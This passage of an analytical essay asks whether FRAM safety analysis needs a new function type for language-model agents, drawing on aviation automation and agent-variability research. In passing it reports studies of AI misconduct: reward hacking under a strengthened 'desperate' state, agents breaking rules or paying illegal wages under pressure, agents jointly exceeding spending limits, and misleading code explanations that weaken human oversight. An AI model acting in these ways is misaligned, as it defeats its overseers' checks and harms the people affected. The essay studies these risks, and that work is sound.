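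This defence works for variation that arises inside the machine, but less well for the output, which is what FRAM analysts are supposed to describe. Dekker and Woods argue that the common claim after the MAX crashes, that the automation had not failed, is true only if "the automation" means the controller and its software, without the sensor, the alerts and the means of taking over. If the function is "to keep the nose at a safe angle", its output was badly wrong on the two flights that crashed, and the downstream functions had to handle that output whether or not the software had followed its design.

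Rayo and colleagues (2025) studied such problems in a larger set of cases by re-analysing eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, and Woods summarises their work. They traced each event step by step, focusing on the automation, to learn how mismatches between the human roles, the machine roles and the actual situation developed and ended.

They found that automated systems can counteract or override a crew's attempts to fix a worsening situation, and can hide one another's faulty behaviour. Systems meant to detect failures can miss them, which delays diagnosis, or raise false alerts, which lead crews to do the wrong thing. Connections between systems can spread a failure that would otherwise have stayed local. In a complicated enough set of systems, an apparent back-up may share a weak point with the equipment it backs up. Crews can also lose track of which system controls what, because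 the automation sometimes changes its configuration without clearly indicating the change.

Much of this agrees with Rasmussen. Rayo and colleagues conclude that the crew is central to resolving automation misbehaviour, mainly by reconfiguring the automated systems. But people can make such adjustments only if the design of the machines allows it, and an automated system that overrides the crew prevents them from doing so.

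The findings also include a case where machines adjust, in that automated systems can compensate for the misbehaviour of other automated systems. This is damping, which Macchi thought technology could not do. Meanwhile, the aircraft may drift into an unusual state from which the crew finds it even harder to recover. The claim that technology does not adjust therefore has to be narrowed. These machines adjusted in ways their designers had provided for, but could not detect when this had stopped helping.

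So in most of the cases, the machines were stable but operated in conditions that nobody had foreseen, and their outputs varied a great deal from the crew's point of view. The eighteen events do not show how common this is, because all of them were incidents or accidents. They also provide little evidence about machines that vary by themselves, since the problems that Rayo and colleagues describe come mainly from bad data, faulty logic and interactions between systems.

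Woltjer and colleagues provide evidence about the other part of the assumption, that people adjust. They put airline crews in a full-flight simulator and gave them combinations of problems that no procedure fully covered. Twelve crews flew a Boeing 747 scenario in which wind and poor visibility forced them to abandon a landing, the autopilot stopped following the heading they had set, and a bird strike then disabled one engine and damaged two others. In a second experiment, ten crews left Amsterdam in an Airbus A330 and had to deal with an overheating engine, a lightning strike, an automatic thrust failure that no manual described, and a storm approaching the airport.

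Industry experts scored the crews on whether they took the actions the experts considered desirable. The researchers selected nine of the 747 crews from the upper and lower ends of the range for closer study. These crews scored between 14% and 71% on handling the damaged engines and between 0% and 75% on the second approach to landing. One crew discussed the engines at length without acting. Another acted immediately with little evaluation, then turned towards the runway so early that it had too little time.

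The A330 crews also differed. In the nine flights the researchers detail, recorded activities ranged from 28 to 200. The four crews that scored highest on anticipating problems all diverted to Brussels, where the weather was better. Four of the five lower-scoring crews landed at Amsterdam, and the fifth tried twice to land there before going to Brussels. Some of the lower-scoring crews got stuck on immediate problems such as managing the engines, while others decided where to land without considering alternatives.

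These results fit FRAM's default for human functions. They also suggest that people are less dependable than Rasmussen's argument implies. In the cockpit, only people could rethink the flight, but some crews did so late or hardly at all.

The researchers describe the work of crew and automation together on four levels: setting goals, planning, carrying out tasks and directly controlling the aircraft. The autopilot made its corrections at the level of direct control, while the crew made goal-setting decisions such as where to land. Crews that moved regularly between the levels tended to do better. Cockpit automation also adjusted constantly to meet its targets, but people decided whether those targets still made sense.

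The experiments could not test whether the machines varied little, because the researchers scripted the faults and gave every crew in a scenario the same ones. The heading failure still did not affect every crew in the same way, because three of the Boeing 747 crews had already switched off the autopilot. To find out how steady a machine is, researchers would have to give it the same task many times, and few people would have expected to learn much from doing that with an autopilot of this kind.

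## The view that no new type is needed

Repeating a task reveals more about a language-model agent than about an autopilot. Hydari and Iqbal note that a coding agent given the same software issue twice might inspect different files, write different tests and design a different fix. This conflicts with FRAM's default assumption that technological functions are stable, but the default can be wrong for agents without the category being wrong. An analyst could keep the agent in the technological type and override the default, or could stop using types to predict variability and describe directly how each function varies. Neither option needs a fourth type, and both have some support in Hollnagel's guide.

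### The agent as a technological function

An agent is software, and Hollnagel writes that the "machines" that perform technological functions usually include information technology. His examples include an "intelligent" assistant. Such assistants could do much less in 2018 than agents can today, but his definition does not depend on how much a machine can do.

The guide also lets an analyst depart from the default for a good reason, as Carlucci and colleagues did for their coding agent. Existing models then need no relabelling, and the agent stays in the same class as the other software around it.

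It is harder to show that the guide's explanation of why technology varies also applies to agents. Hollnagel names two internal sources of variability and several external ones.

| Source in the guide | Origin | Closest match in a language-model agent | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner workings that nobody really knows | Internal | A model too large for anyone to trace how it reaches an answer | Good, but explains only part of the variation |
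| Wear of physical parts | Internal | Ageing servers; the model itself does not wear out | Poor |
| Improper maintenance | External | Out-of-date instructions or broken connections to tools | Good |
| Unsuitable operating conditions, especially beyond the design specification | External | Tasks unlike those the developers tested | Partial, because the limits are seldom exact |
| Faulty instruments and sensors | External | Tools that return wrong or outdated data | Good |
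| Overloading | External | Busy servers, which can delay or slightly change the output | Good, though ordinary load is enough |
| Misuse | External | Users who give the agent work it is not meant to do | Good |

Most of the external sources carry over easily, but the internal ones are more of a problem. Suppose a model's software always picks the most probable token and its hardware always adds numbers in the same order. Nobody could say in advance how this model would answer a new question, but it would answer the same question the same way every time. Not knowing how a machine works inside makes its output hard to predict, but does not make identical runs differ. It does help explain why two slightly different requests can be handled very differently.

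The random draw of tokens makes otherwise identical runs differ, and the guide does not account for it. Hollnagel names two sources of internal variability in technological functions, unknown inner workings and physical wear, and writes that there are no other significant ones. The draw is neither, because engineers understand it well and build it in on purpose.

The list also leaves out cases where the supplier replaces the model. Hollnagel mentions improper maintenance, but an update can be proper and still change how the agent works. An analyst could deal with this by adding an upstream function, such as "to update the model", and treating the change as a coupling.

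A more serious gap is that every item on the list except complexity is a fault in the machine or in how people treat it. Agents also vary because they respond to what happens. In one of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, a data-analysis agent writes code, runs it, reads the error message and revises the code. Two runs may differ because only one hit an error, and in that run the retry makes the work succeed. An analyst who relies on the guide's list will look for ways the agent gets worse and may miss variation that helps.

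Supporters of the override can reply that the list is easy to extend. In a FRAM model, analysts can mention internal and external sources only in a function's free-text description, so adding "random sampling" and "retries after errors" would take two lines.

### What an override leaves open

An analyst who overrides the default of low variability for "To generate and execute code changes" still has to decide whether the code is likely to be late, imprecise or both, and how often. One analyst might expect quick but faulty code, and another good code that takes too long. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts using the same sources would plausibly identify different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which are meant to make judgements open to checking.

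The human and organisational defaults give a little more guidance, because they indicate how fast and how far performance may change. FRAM has no comparable description of technology that varies.

One reply is that the human default is not very informative either. An analyst cannot tell from "high frequency, large amplitude" whether a particular nurse will be late with a particular report. Hollnagel advises asking the people who do the work, for example, how they adjust to different conditions and what they do when information is missing. An analyst can ask similar questions of the people who run an agent and read its logs.

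The analyst can also use the reason for the override to look for a replacement. If the agent varies because of random sampling, the analyst can repeat one task many times and compare the outputs. If it varies because its tools return outdated data, the analyst can change the data and see how the output changes.

Hydari and Iqbal note that managers, product owners, instructors and researchers often already worry that an agent will act differently from one run to the next. They are therefore more likely to look for variation in a technological function when it is an agent than when it is older software. They will probably override the default, but FRAM gives them little help in choosing new values.

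### Functions described without their performers

If the technological default is wrong for agents and an analyst has to work out each agent's variability anyway, the types may not be worth keeping as predictors. Hollnagel keeps them for practical rather than theoretical reasons, and participants at the 2009 FRAM workshop had already asked whether the method needed them.

Later work on the method goes further. Slater (2025), in *What is a Function in FRAM?*, treats a function as a black box. The analyst specifies what goes in and what comes out, and how the function works "doesn't matter". Slater's *The FRAM Function as a Turing Machine* (2025) compares a function with an automaton, an abstract machine that follows formal rules. *Using a Metadata Approach to Extend the Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (2024) calls functions "agent agnostic", where "agent" means any performer, human or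 otherwise.

This approach suits work that different performers do at different times. Suppose a clerk settles refund requests during the day and a language-model agent settles them at night. With types, the function "to settle a refund request" would be human by day and technological by night, although the customer needs the same result. Without types, the analyst would have one function with two sets of values for timing and precision.

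However, Slater also gives a reason to keep track of who or what performs a function. Every function needs a minimum input quality to operate. Designers may specify this minimum for a physical component, but researchers have to observe it for people. Slater reports that functions operated by people may tolerate poor inputs much better, because people adapt. If so, two functions with the same output under good conditions could respond very differently to a vague instruction or a missing document.

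An analyst can record who or what performs a function without inferring the function's variability from that. *Defining the Functional Resonance Analysis space* combines FRAM with a framework that has one dimension for the level of abstraction and another for the agents involved. In the refund example, "clerk" and "language-model agent" would be entries on the agent dimension, and the analyst would still have to find out how each handles a poor input.

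### Entering variability function by function

The FRAM Model Visualiser, the software that analysts use to draw FRAM models, has also moved away from types. According to *Using a Metadata Approach*, early versions let the user label a function as technical, human or organisational and choose a level of timing and precision. The program then drew a wavy line on functions that varied. Users wanted to define their own measures, so the developer, Hill, stopped adding fixed settings and created a metadata layer, which lets users attach a list of named values to a function. A value can be a fixed number, text or an equation that uses values from upstream functions.

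The paper illustrates this with an electric kettle. The function "To boil water" has a value called TEMPERATURE, which the program calculates as follows:

temperature = starting temperature + (power × time) ÷ (quantity of water × heat capacity)

The other functions supply the numbers. If a 1,000-watt kettle heats 1,000 grams of water from 20°C for five minutes, the water reaches 91.7°C, and the next function rates the tea as "Good". With twice as much water, it reaches only 55.85°C, and the rating is "Weak".

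To represent variation, the user can replace the fixed starting temperature with a random whole number from 10 to 30, or with a draw from a normal distribution, and run the model repeatedly. The value Activate lets a function switch between outputs. In the paper's example, a function follows Plan A if it has at least 70 units of material and Plan B otherwise. An analyst could combine random values with Activate to make a simulated refund agent check the account in some runs and ask the customer a question in others. None of these calculations depends on the function's type.

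Patriarca, Di Gravio and Costantino (2017), in *A Monte Carlo evolution of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, object to predicting a function's variability from its type. They argue that this unrealistically gives every technological function in a model the same variability. Instead, they assign variability to each function individually and use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random draws.

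They score timing as 1 for on time, 2 for too early, 3 for too late and 4 for not at all. Precision runs from 1 for precise to 3 for imprecise, and they add a fourth category, wrong, which scores 4. They multiply the two scores, then apply one factor for how the downstream function responds to the timing and another for how it responds to the precision. A factor of 2 means the downstream function amplifies the variation, 1 means no effect and 0.5 means damping. An output that is too late and imprecise scores 3 × 3 = 9, which becomes 36 if the downstream function amplifies both problems and 2.25 if it damps both. A last factor, never below 1, represents the conditions of the scenario.

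Each function gets a probability distribution, because a single score would imply that it always behaves the same way. For example, an output that the analyst classes as "on time" is on time in 70% of draws, too early in 15%, too late in 10% and absent in 5%. The simulation produces a distribution of results for every coupling. A coupling counts as critical if too small a share of its results falls below a threshold the analyst chooses.

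This format suits an agent that usually does well but occasionally does something strange. Patriarca and colleagues similarly say that ordinary instruments are generally precise and on time but may have rare, unpredictable errors and delays.

Their own example analyses how aircraft or vehicles come to be on a runway when they should not be. Three experts supplied the numbers, including how strongly four conditions affect each function. They judged that the controllers' data display and the cockpit alert are sensitive only to outside disruption, such as an earthquake or a blackout, while monitoring and planning, which people do, are sensitive to all four conditions. These judgements may be correct, but they show how experts can reintroduce the expectation that technology is steady through the values they fill in, even without official types.

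### The Hirose and Sawaragi model

In *Development of FRAM Model Based on Structure of Complex Adaptive Systems*, Hirose and Sawaragi (2019) calculate how functions and their working conditions change one another. They return to the eleven performance conditions from the 2004 checklist and score each from 0 to 100, where higher is better. All functions share one set of scores.

Some conditions depend on others. For example, the quality of crew collaboration depends on the organisation, circadian rhythm and quality of communication. The model updates the score x of such a condition from the scores y₁ to yₖ of the k conditions it depends on:

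new x = x + [(y₁ − x) + … + (yₖ − x)] ÷ k

The old score cancels out, so the new score is the average of the other conditions' scores. If the three conditions that affect crew collaboration score 80, 50 and 20, the score for crew collaboration becomes 50.

The model then converts the scores into a probability of failure for each function. It uses a version of CREAM, Hollnagel's 1998 method, that adds fuzzy logic, so a condition can belong partly to one category and partly to another. CREAM uses four overlapping modes to describe how well performers control their work. The probability of failure is below 0.01 in the best mode, "strategic", and is above 0.1 and can approach 1 in the worst, "scrambled". The "tactical" and "opportunistic" modes lie between them.

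A change in one function next affects the functions downstream. If p is a downstream function's probability of failure, its new value is:

new p = p + average change in the upstream functions' probabilities of failure

Finally, the change feeds back into the working conditions:

new x = x × (old p ÷ new p)

Suppose the failure probabilities of two upstream functions rise by 0.02 and 0.04. The average increase is 0.03, so a downstream function's failure probability rises from 0.03 to 0.06. Because this probability has doubled, a condition that scored 80 falls to 40. All functions share the conditions, so the lower score affects every function in the next round. A small disturbance can therefore spread through the model even if no function has failed.

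The model applies the same equations to every function, so it does not use types. But CREAM was designed to assess human performance, and Hirose and Sawaragi's own case is pharmacists dispensing drugs. Applying CREAM's conditions to every function in effect treats a pump or a program as a kind of worker. *Envisioning Emergent Behaviors of Socio-Technical Systems Based on Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hirose, 2020) lets analysts weight each condition, so they could set the weight of circadian rhythm to zero for a language-model agent. They would still have to add conditions that matter to agents, such as instruction wording, model version and sampling settings.

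Another mismatch is that Hirose and Sawaragi define variability as a change in a function's probability of failure. If an agent fails at random in one run out of five under constant working conditions, its probability of failure stays at 0.2, so by this definition it does not vary, even though the people who receive its work do not know which result they will get. The model is therefore better suited to variation caused by changing conditions than to randomness within an agent. The distributions that Patriarca and colleagues use can represent both.

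### Working without data

All of these techniques need numbers, which are hard to get for a new system. According to the FRAM website's page *FRAM Methodology Developments*, analysts assign variability from experience, one aspect at a time. Slater calls the variability in early FRAM work "mainly speculation", inferred from watching systems in practice. Hirose writes that the curves linking scores to categories should ideally rest on statistics or expert knowledge, but uses simple triangles instead. An analyst who has never seen a particular agent at work has no experience to draw on, and may not be able to borrow any. Carlucci and colleagues say that a definitive assessment of their scenario would need operational data that are not public.

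Defaults are useful in this situation because they are available before anyone has built the system, require no extra work, and help a team with limited time decide which functions to examine first. An analyst without types or data has to treat every function as equally uncertain or guess.

Precise-looking guesses can also hide how little anyone knows, because a probability of 0.15 looks like a measurement even if it is only an expert's guess. FRAM models in general have had little checking of this kind, and *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model* notes a lack of formal testing.

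Supporters of dropping types have two good replies. One is that agents are much easier to measure than people. Woltjer and colleagues needed full-flight simulators and 22 crews to learn how flight crews vary. *Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic*, which compares human drivers with automation, used a driving simulator study and interviews to identify how human drivers vary. A team can give an agent the same task hundreds of times without tiring it or letting it remember earlier attempts.

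The other reply is that a simulation can show whether the missing data matter. The analyst can run the model twice, assuming first that the agent varies little and then that it varies a lot. If the same couplings are critical both times, a better estimate would not change the conclusion much. If they differ, the analyst knows what to measure first.

These replies work best for a team that already has the agent and a realistic place to test it. A test run covers only the conditions people thought to include, as a FRAM model of a Formula 1 pit stop illustrates. *Using a Metadata Approach* reports that the model, built from the official rules, predicted a tyre change of about 2.5 seconds. Real teams had managed 1.8 seconds, because mechanics moved their wheel guns towards the car before it stopped and released the car before the jack was fully down. In one race, an early release broke the front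 jack man's leg. New rules then added interlocks and monitoring, and times returned to nearly 2.5 seconds. The original numbers described the prescribed work well but left out the adjustments that made the teams faster and caused the injury.

An analyst who takes an agent's variability from its specification, or from a few tidy test tasks, could make the same mistake. The measurements may also become invalid when the supplier changes the model. Dropping types is therefore a reasonable choice for a team that can test its agent under working conditions and repeat the tests after updates. A team still deciding whether to buy an agent, or how to design the work around it, needs an initial expectation of the agent's variability. If the technological default is wrong, the team will probably base that expectation on a more familiar kind of performer, such as a person or an organisation.

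## The view that an agent fits the human or the organisational type

A team that compares its agent to a person or an organisation can use FRAM's default for that type. Human functions vary with high frequency and large amplitude, which seems to suit an agent well. A refund agent may change course within seconds when a customer mentions a new detail, and its work can range from excellent to badly wrong. Often a person did the job before, so the organisation is already prepared for human variation. For example, a supervisor may check a sample of refunds, and customers know how to complain.

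By default, organisational functions in FRAM vary with low frequency and large amplitude. This fits how an agent changes when the supplier replaces its model, which happens rarely but can make a big difference.

An agent does not literally meet the definition of either type. Hollnagel defines human functions as the work of individuals or small groups, and organisational functions as the work of groups of people whose activities are explicitly organised. Classifying an agent as either type therefore means borrowing that type's default assumptions about variability. This is reasonable only if agents vary in much the same way as people or organisations do, and under much the same conditions.

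### People and machines described as one kind of agent

Some researchers already describe people and machines in the same terms. *Systemic Cognition* (2025), a theoretical paper that draws mainly on aviation, defines any "system", human or machine, by its role, the context in which that role is valid, and the resources it can use. Systems can be resources for each other, as a captain and a first officer are. If airlines move to a single pilot, an artificial copilot or a remote operator on the ground would have to take over when that pilot falls ill, and the same definition covers both.

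*The machine as a partner* applies similar definitions to virtual assistants for fighter pilots. It argues that people can be "automated" too, through long training or by following a checklist, and that both kinds of automation become rigid in unexpected situations. It calls the machine a partner rather than a teammate, because a partner is associated with the team in a common activity but is not a member of it.

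Torsi, Bonelli and colleagues, in *Cognitive Resilience and Human-AI Teaming in Air Traffic Control* (2025), call a controller and an AI system two "cognitive agents" that work as "intelligent nodes" in one network. But they say people are good at handling ambiguity and at finding a plausible explanation from incomplete information, while AI is good at finding patterns in large amounts of data. Their example is CODA, a system under development in which software takes over some of a controller's tasks when it predicts that the workload will be too high. The software bases this prediction partly on physiological signs of stress and fatigue, which only the human can show.

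FRAM analysts have also treated people and machines as agents in the same model. Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues (2023), in *Systems-theoretic interdependence analysis in robot-assisted warehouse management*, studied a warehouse where people work alongside mobile robots. For each exchange between two agents, they asked whether one could observe, predict and redirect what the other was doing. They left out the workers' mental models and the robots' computational models so they could ask the same questions about both.

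This literature gives good reasons for using one vocabulary but much less support for using one default. *Systemic Cognition* also makes Rasmussen's point that people have to solve the unexpected problems. Calling both a controller and a program "agents" does not specify how much each varies.

### Testing the sources of human variability

Those who assign agents to the human type can point out that FRAM describes outputs, so it should not matter why an agent's output looks like a person's. But Hollnagel tells analysts to use their knowledge of internal and external sources of variability to propose how an output will vary. If these sources differ between agents and people, an agent may resemble a person under ordinary conditions and behave quite differently when conditions change.

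| Source of human variability | Does an agent have it? | Likely cause in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue, illness and bodily needs | No | None, since a model has no body |
| Stress and workload | Counterpart | Representations of emotion in the model; tasks that become hard to do within the rules |
| Daily rhythm | Counterpart | Probably the load on the supplier's servers |
| Personality and cognitive style | Counterpart | Training, with the same result in every copy |
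| Bias in judgement | Yes, though sometimes in the opposite direction | Mainly pretraining, the first and largest stage of training |
| Peer pressure and unspoken norms | Yes, but in a different pattern | Other agents' or people's opinions in the model's context |
| Organisational expectations | Yes, but with less response to personal rewards | Instructions and descriptions of the situation |

Fatigue is the clearest difference between an agent and a person. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models trained on human text presumably learn what fatigue and hunger are, but that AI assistants rarely express such states outside role-play. An agent's work can still get worse during a long run, for example because an early mistake remains in its context. Starting a new run removes the mistake at once, whereas a tired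 nurse needs sleep to recover.

Stress has a closer counterpart in language models. Sofroniew and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and identified a pattern of internal activity for each emotion. According to The Decoder, when they artificially strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the model did more reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task properly), and when they strengthened "calm", it did less. In some cases the model cheated while its written reasoning looked calm and methodical. The researchers found no emotional state that persisted in the model's internal activity, though the model can keep track of one by looking back at earlier text. So, unlike human stress, which can last for days, this kind of stress probably does not carry over to a new run.

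*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes another counterpart of stress, this one in the agent's situation rather than in the model. Pressure builds during a task as the actions that comply with the rules become harder, slower or impossible. Two agents that run on the same model can therefore be under different pressure. Hollnagel lists stress as an internal source of variability, but for agents this kind of pressure is at least partly external. People also become less vigilant when they have too little to do, but an agent that does nothing between requests doesn't have this problem.

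A language model's performance can vary with the time of day, so circadian rhythm may deserve some weight when a model such as Hirose's is applied to an agent. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly patterns accounted for about 20% of the variance in its average scores. The researchers suspect that suppliers save computing power when their servers are busy, for example by switching to compressed models, but they did not test this. If they are right, the rhythm depends on when the supplier's customers are awake, and changing the agent's shift pattern would not have the effect it has on a person.

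Personality and cognitive style also have counterparts, because developers train a model to play a particular character and models respond differently to the same situation. But every copy of a model has the same training, so ten copies of one agent vary much less in personality than ten nurses in a hospital do.

A language model's biases can look very human. For example, a model may prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, looked for the origin of 32 such biases in two older models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They trained the pretrained version of each model separately on its own and the other model's instruction data, which teach a model to follow requests. The resulting patterns of bias depended more on the pretrained model than on the instruction data.

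A model's bias can also run in the opposite direction to the human one. People tend to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one test of this tendency, where positive scores match the human bias, the original instruction-trained version of T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo's scored −0.32. An analyst who predicted this bias from the human type would have been right about T5 and wrong about OLMo.

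Language models, like people, yield more to peer pressure from their own group, but group membership affects them less. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models the same wrong answer from each of seven peers. Without group labels, the models switched to that answer 13.3% of the time. This rose to 16.7% when the peers were said to belong to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they were said to belong to another. In an earlier study of people, the corresponding figures were 32%, 58% and 8%.

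People and models differed more when one peer gave the correct answer. In a classic experiment with people, a single correct ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. When a majority from the model's own group was wrong, a correct ally from that group made almost no difference, and one from the other group raised conformity to 21.4%. Asking the models to reason before answering reduced conformity more than an ally did, and halved it when the peers had no group labels.

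Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, used a question with no correct answer. They told each of six models whether it preferred a banana or an apple and that some colleagues preferred the other, then asked it to vote on which fruit the group should display. Four models conformed more often when the others could see who had voted for what. Five did so when the vote would also affect a later evaluation. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the loss of anonymity but reacted strongly to the evaluation, and the smallest Llama model reacted to neither. An analysis of another model's internal activity suggested that conforming to fit in and conforming to be right may rest on different mechanisms, even though both produce the same vote.

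Organisational expectations affect models and people in broadly similar ways. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) uses 1,200 business scenarios built from 200 cases in which a rule conflicts with a company's goal. In one case, a major customer threatens to leave unless the company builds a special feature that its rules forbid. Each case appears once by itself and five more times with a different pressure added each time, such as an executive who privately authorises an exception. Models and human participants could follow the rule, break it or pass the decision to a superior. Advanced models mostly followed the human pattern, but they stuck to the rule much more than people did when breaking it would earn a bonus or a promotion.

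Many of these similarities are real, and they make the human default a better first guess for an agent's output than "no significant variability". The differences matter most when an analyst recommends how to reduce the variation. For example, shorter shifts help tired people but do nothing for an agent. Adding a dissenting member may help a committee of people but make a committee of models worse.

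### Testing the organisational type

Carlucci and colleagues call the replacement of an agent's model a "model swap discontinuity". The agent's variability changes abruptly, but the monitoring by people and software is still set up for the previous model. Such a swap fits the low frequency and large amplitude of organisational variability, but it does not fit Macchi's reason for the low frequency, which was that organisations have high inertia. A company that rewrites its procedures usually gives the people who depend on it some time to notice, while a new model can take over between two requests.

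Replacing the model is also an organisational decision, made by the supplier or the company using the agent. An analyst who adds the upstream function "to update the model" can class that function as organisational and give the agent's own function another type. Model replacement is therefore a weak reason to classify a single agent as organisational.

Groups of agents provide a better reason to use the organisational type. Hollnagel describes organisational functions as functions of the system itself, not of the people in it, and a group of agents can produce results that no member produces alone. *EAIR* (2026) tested groups of customer service agents that could each approve payments of up to $20, under a shared limit of $40 per quarter. The agents exceeded the shared limit in 48 of 60 simulated quarters, in 47 of them through payments by several agents that were each permitted individually.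 In FRAM, this would be an emergent outcome, and an analyst who looked at the agents one by one could easily miss it. But Hollnagel also counts small groups of people as performers of human functions, so several agents are not enough to make a function organisational.

Hollnagel's internal sources of organisational variability include communication, the authority gradient (how much rank affects people's behaviour), culture and memory. All of these have counterparts in groups of agents. Like people in organisations, the *EAIR* agents could have access to the spending limit and still fail to apply it to the next payment. Rank matters too, since Kawarada and colleagues found that models acted much like people under pressures that included the executive's private instruction.

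The evidence for culture is more anecdotal. Soffer and colleagues mention an investigation of an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and strongly pressured one another to follow new group norms.

Memory can build up outside the agents. Carlucci and colleagues describe a loop in which a coding agent writes code, the company adds it to its codebase, and the agent reads that codebase when it starts its next task. Like an organisation's memory, the codebase outlasts any individual worker or run. Over months, its tests and documentation increasingly reflect the agent's own judgements, so a systematic bias in the agent can end up in the tests that should catch it.

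The external sources include regulation and commercial pressure. A new law affects an agent mainly when somebody changes its instructions, permissions or model, or when the agent looks the law up. In the model by Carlucci and colleagues, one function sets the policies for the developer, the agent, the review of its code and the monitoring. If those policies are out of date, all four functions perform worse.

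Commercial pressure can strongly affect how agents behave. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) describes simulated economies in which a performance target rose in steps. In one of them, the last step required wages below the legal minimum, and five models paid illegal wages while three did not. All eight paid legal wages in a comparison where the target never required illegal ones. Compliance broke down within a single phase, not gradually. The experimenters raised the target only once every ten periods, so the timing of this change came from them and not from any inertia in the agents, even though it resembles the rare, large change that FRAM expects of organisations.

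A commercial setting alone does not always have this effect. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), agents ran simulated coffee businesses and tried to maximise net income, with no fixed target. The researchers observed no misconduct, and no agent traded with or messaged its rival roaster.

The organisational type therefore covers many of the right things to examine in a group of agents, including some that an analyst might overlook if the agents were classed as technology. Its default assumption that performance varies at a low frequency is less reliable. Culture and memory make a human organisation slow to change because people take time to learn and unlearn habits. A group of agents keeps much of its equivalent of culture and memory in instructions and files, which somebody can replace in a minute.

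### Different types at different timescales

The human and organisational defaults may both fit the same agent over different periods. Within a run, its variation resembles the human default because it responds to each new message or error, and its next action can differ greatly from the last. Over a year, its variation may be closer to the organisational default, with the biggest changes coming from one or two new models.

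Variation between runs of the same model is harder to assign to either type. Tschisgale and Wulff describe each answer as a random draw from a range of possible answers. If the range stays the same, single answers vary but their average over many runs is steady, as with rolls of a die. Their own results showed daily and weekly patterns but no upward or downward trend over the three months. They also cite earlier studies in which the performance of hosted models changed from month to month and physics solutions generated six weeks apart received significantly different scores.

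An analyst studying one customer's refund should therefore expect something like human variation, while the technological default may be more accurate for studying the average error rate over a month. Unlike a person, the agent does not learn from earlier cases unless its software stores them and supplies them again.

Analysts can already handle some of these differences with FRAM's background functions. In Hollnagel's example, an instruction stays in the background while someone follows it. If the analyst studies a much longer period, in which the instruction may change, writing and maintaining it becomes the function of interest. Carlucci and colleagues treat policies and computing infrastructure as stable during one coding task. An analyst can treat the choice of model the same way, leaving it in the background when studying a single refund and moving it to the foreground when studying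 a year of refunds.

This avoids giving one function two contradictory defaults, and it reminds the analyst to decide what period the analysis covers. It also explains why two people could disagree about an agent if one had watched it for an afternoon and the other had managed it for two years.

Changing the agent's type with the length of the study is more awkward. The type depends on the performer, which is the same whether the study lasts an hour or a year. People and organisations also vary on several timescales. A nurse's performance changes from minute to minute but also improves over a career, and an emergency department can be calm at noon and overwhelmed at one o'clock. If an agent gets a separate default for each timescale, nurses and hospitals arguably should too.

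Changes on one timescale can also affect another. A supplier may replace the model while a long task is under way, and in the codebase loop, small choices in single runs add up over months. An analyst who studied each period separately could miss both effects.

Finally, an analyst who relies on the human default may not expect shared variation, in which many copies of an agent change together. Replacing one clerk does not usually change how the others work, but if a company uses the same model to settle refunds and to check them, a single update can change both functions at once.

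## The case for a fourth type

If one update can change every copy of an agent at once, the human default omits something important, and the technological default omits even more. FRAM could instead add a fourth type of function. Carlucci and colleagues, who overrode the technological default in their study of a coding agent, suggest that the method may benefit from a formal extension for functions that are "neither traditionally technological nor human". They do not say what the extension would contain, but their description of the agent is a good starting point for defining it.

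### The coding-agent study

The researchers wanted to know how an AI company could lose control when its engineers use one of its own models to write code. They define loss of control as the point when people can no longer reliably restrict, check, reverse or stop the AI's changes to code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. They used two safety methods to look for gaps in published safety rules and for control actions that could be unsafe, and a third, FRAM, to ask whether ordinary variation could lead to a loss of control even if every safeguard worked as designed.

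Their model has four foreground functions and two background functions.

| Function | Role | Performer | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| To develop software using an AI agent | Foreground | Developer | Task description, approvals during the session, proposed change |
| To generate and execute code changes | Foreground | Agent and the software that runs it | Code with a written explanation, session logs |
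| To integrate changes into the codebase | Foreground | Automated checks, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer | Deployed code, updated codebase |
| To monitor and oversee agent activity | Foreground | Automated monitoring and a human analyst | Risk score |
| To provide development infrastructure and compute | Background | Platform engineers | Computing power, file and network access, logging |
| To set and maintain policies, permissions, and constraints | Background | Safety team, company leaders, platform and security staff | Agent's standing instructions, permissions, review rules, alert thresholds |

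The decision to integrate a change draws on outputs from four other functions: the developer's submission, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules and the monitor's risk score. The risk score may arrive too late to inform that decision, when the change is already in the codebase, because monitoring takes place after a session ends. OpenAI, whose public documents are among the study's sources, reports a review delay of 30 minutes.

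The agent's code ranges from correct and well structured to subtly wrong, with security flaws that look like reasonable design choices. Its explanation can be accurate or misleading, and it can be misleading even when the agent isn't trying to deceive. For example, the agent may wrongly conclude that a security check is redundant and give this as the reason for removing it.

Fast output can also cause problems, because developers and reviewers then see less need to examine the code. FRAM's simple timing scale does not describe this well, since the code is not "too early" when nobody needed it to arrive later. Speed and quantity, two of the ten dimensions in the FRAM glossary, fit better.

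Carlucci and colleagues trace the agent's variation to several internal sources: the limits of the model's abilities, random sampling, possible conflicts between its training and security goals, and a tendency to be helpful at the expense of caution. The external sources are the company's instructions and permissions, the developer's task description and the existing code.

### Human-like variation at machine speed

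The researchers describe the agent's variability as "human-like", meaning that it is high in frequency and amplitude and depends on context. But the agent works at machine speed and scale and lacks the social accountability and situational awareness that restrain people.

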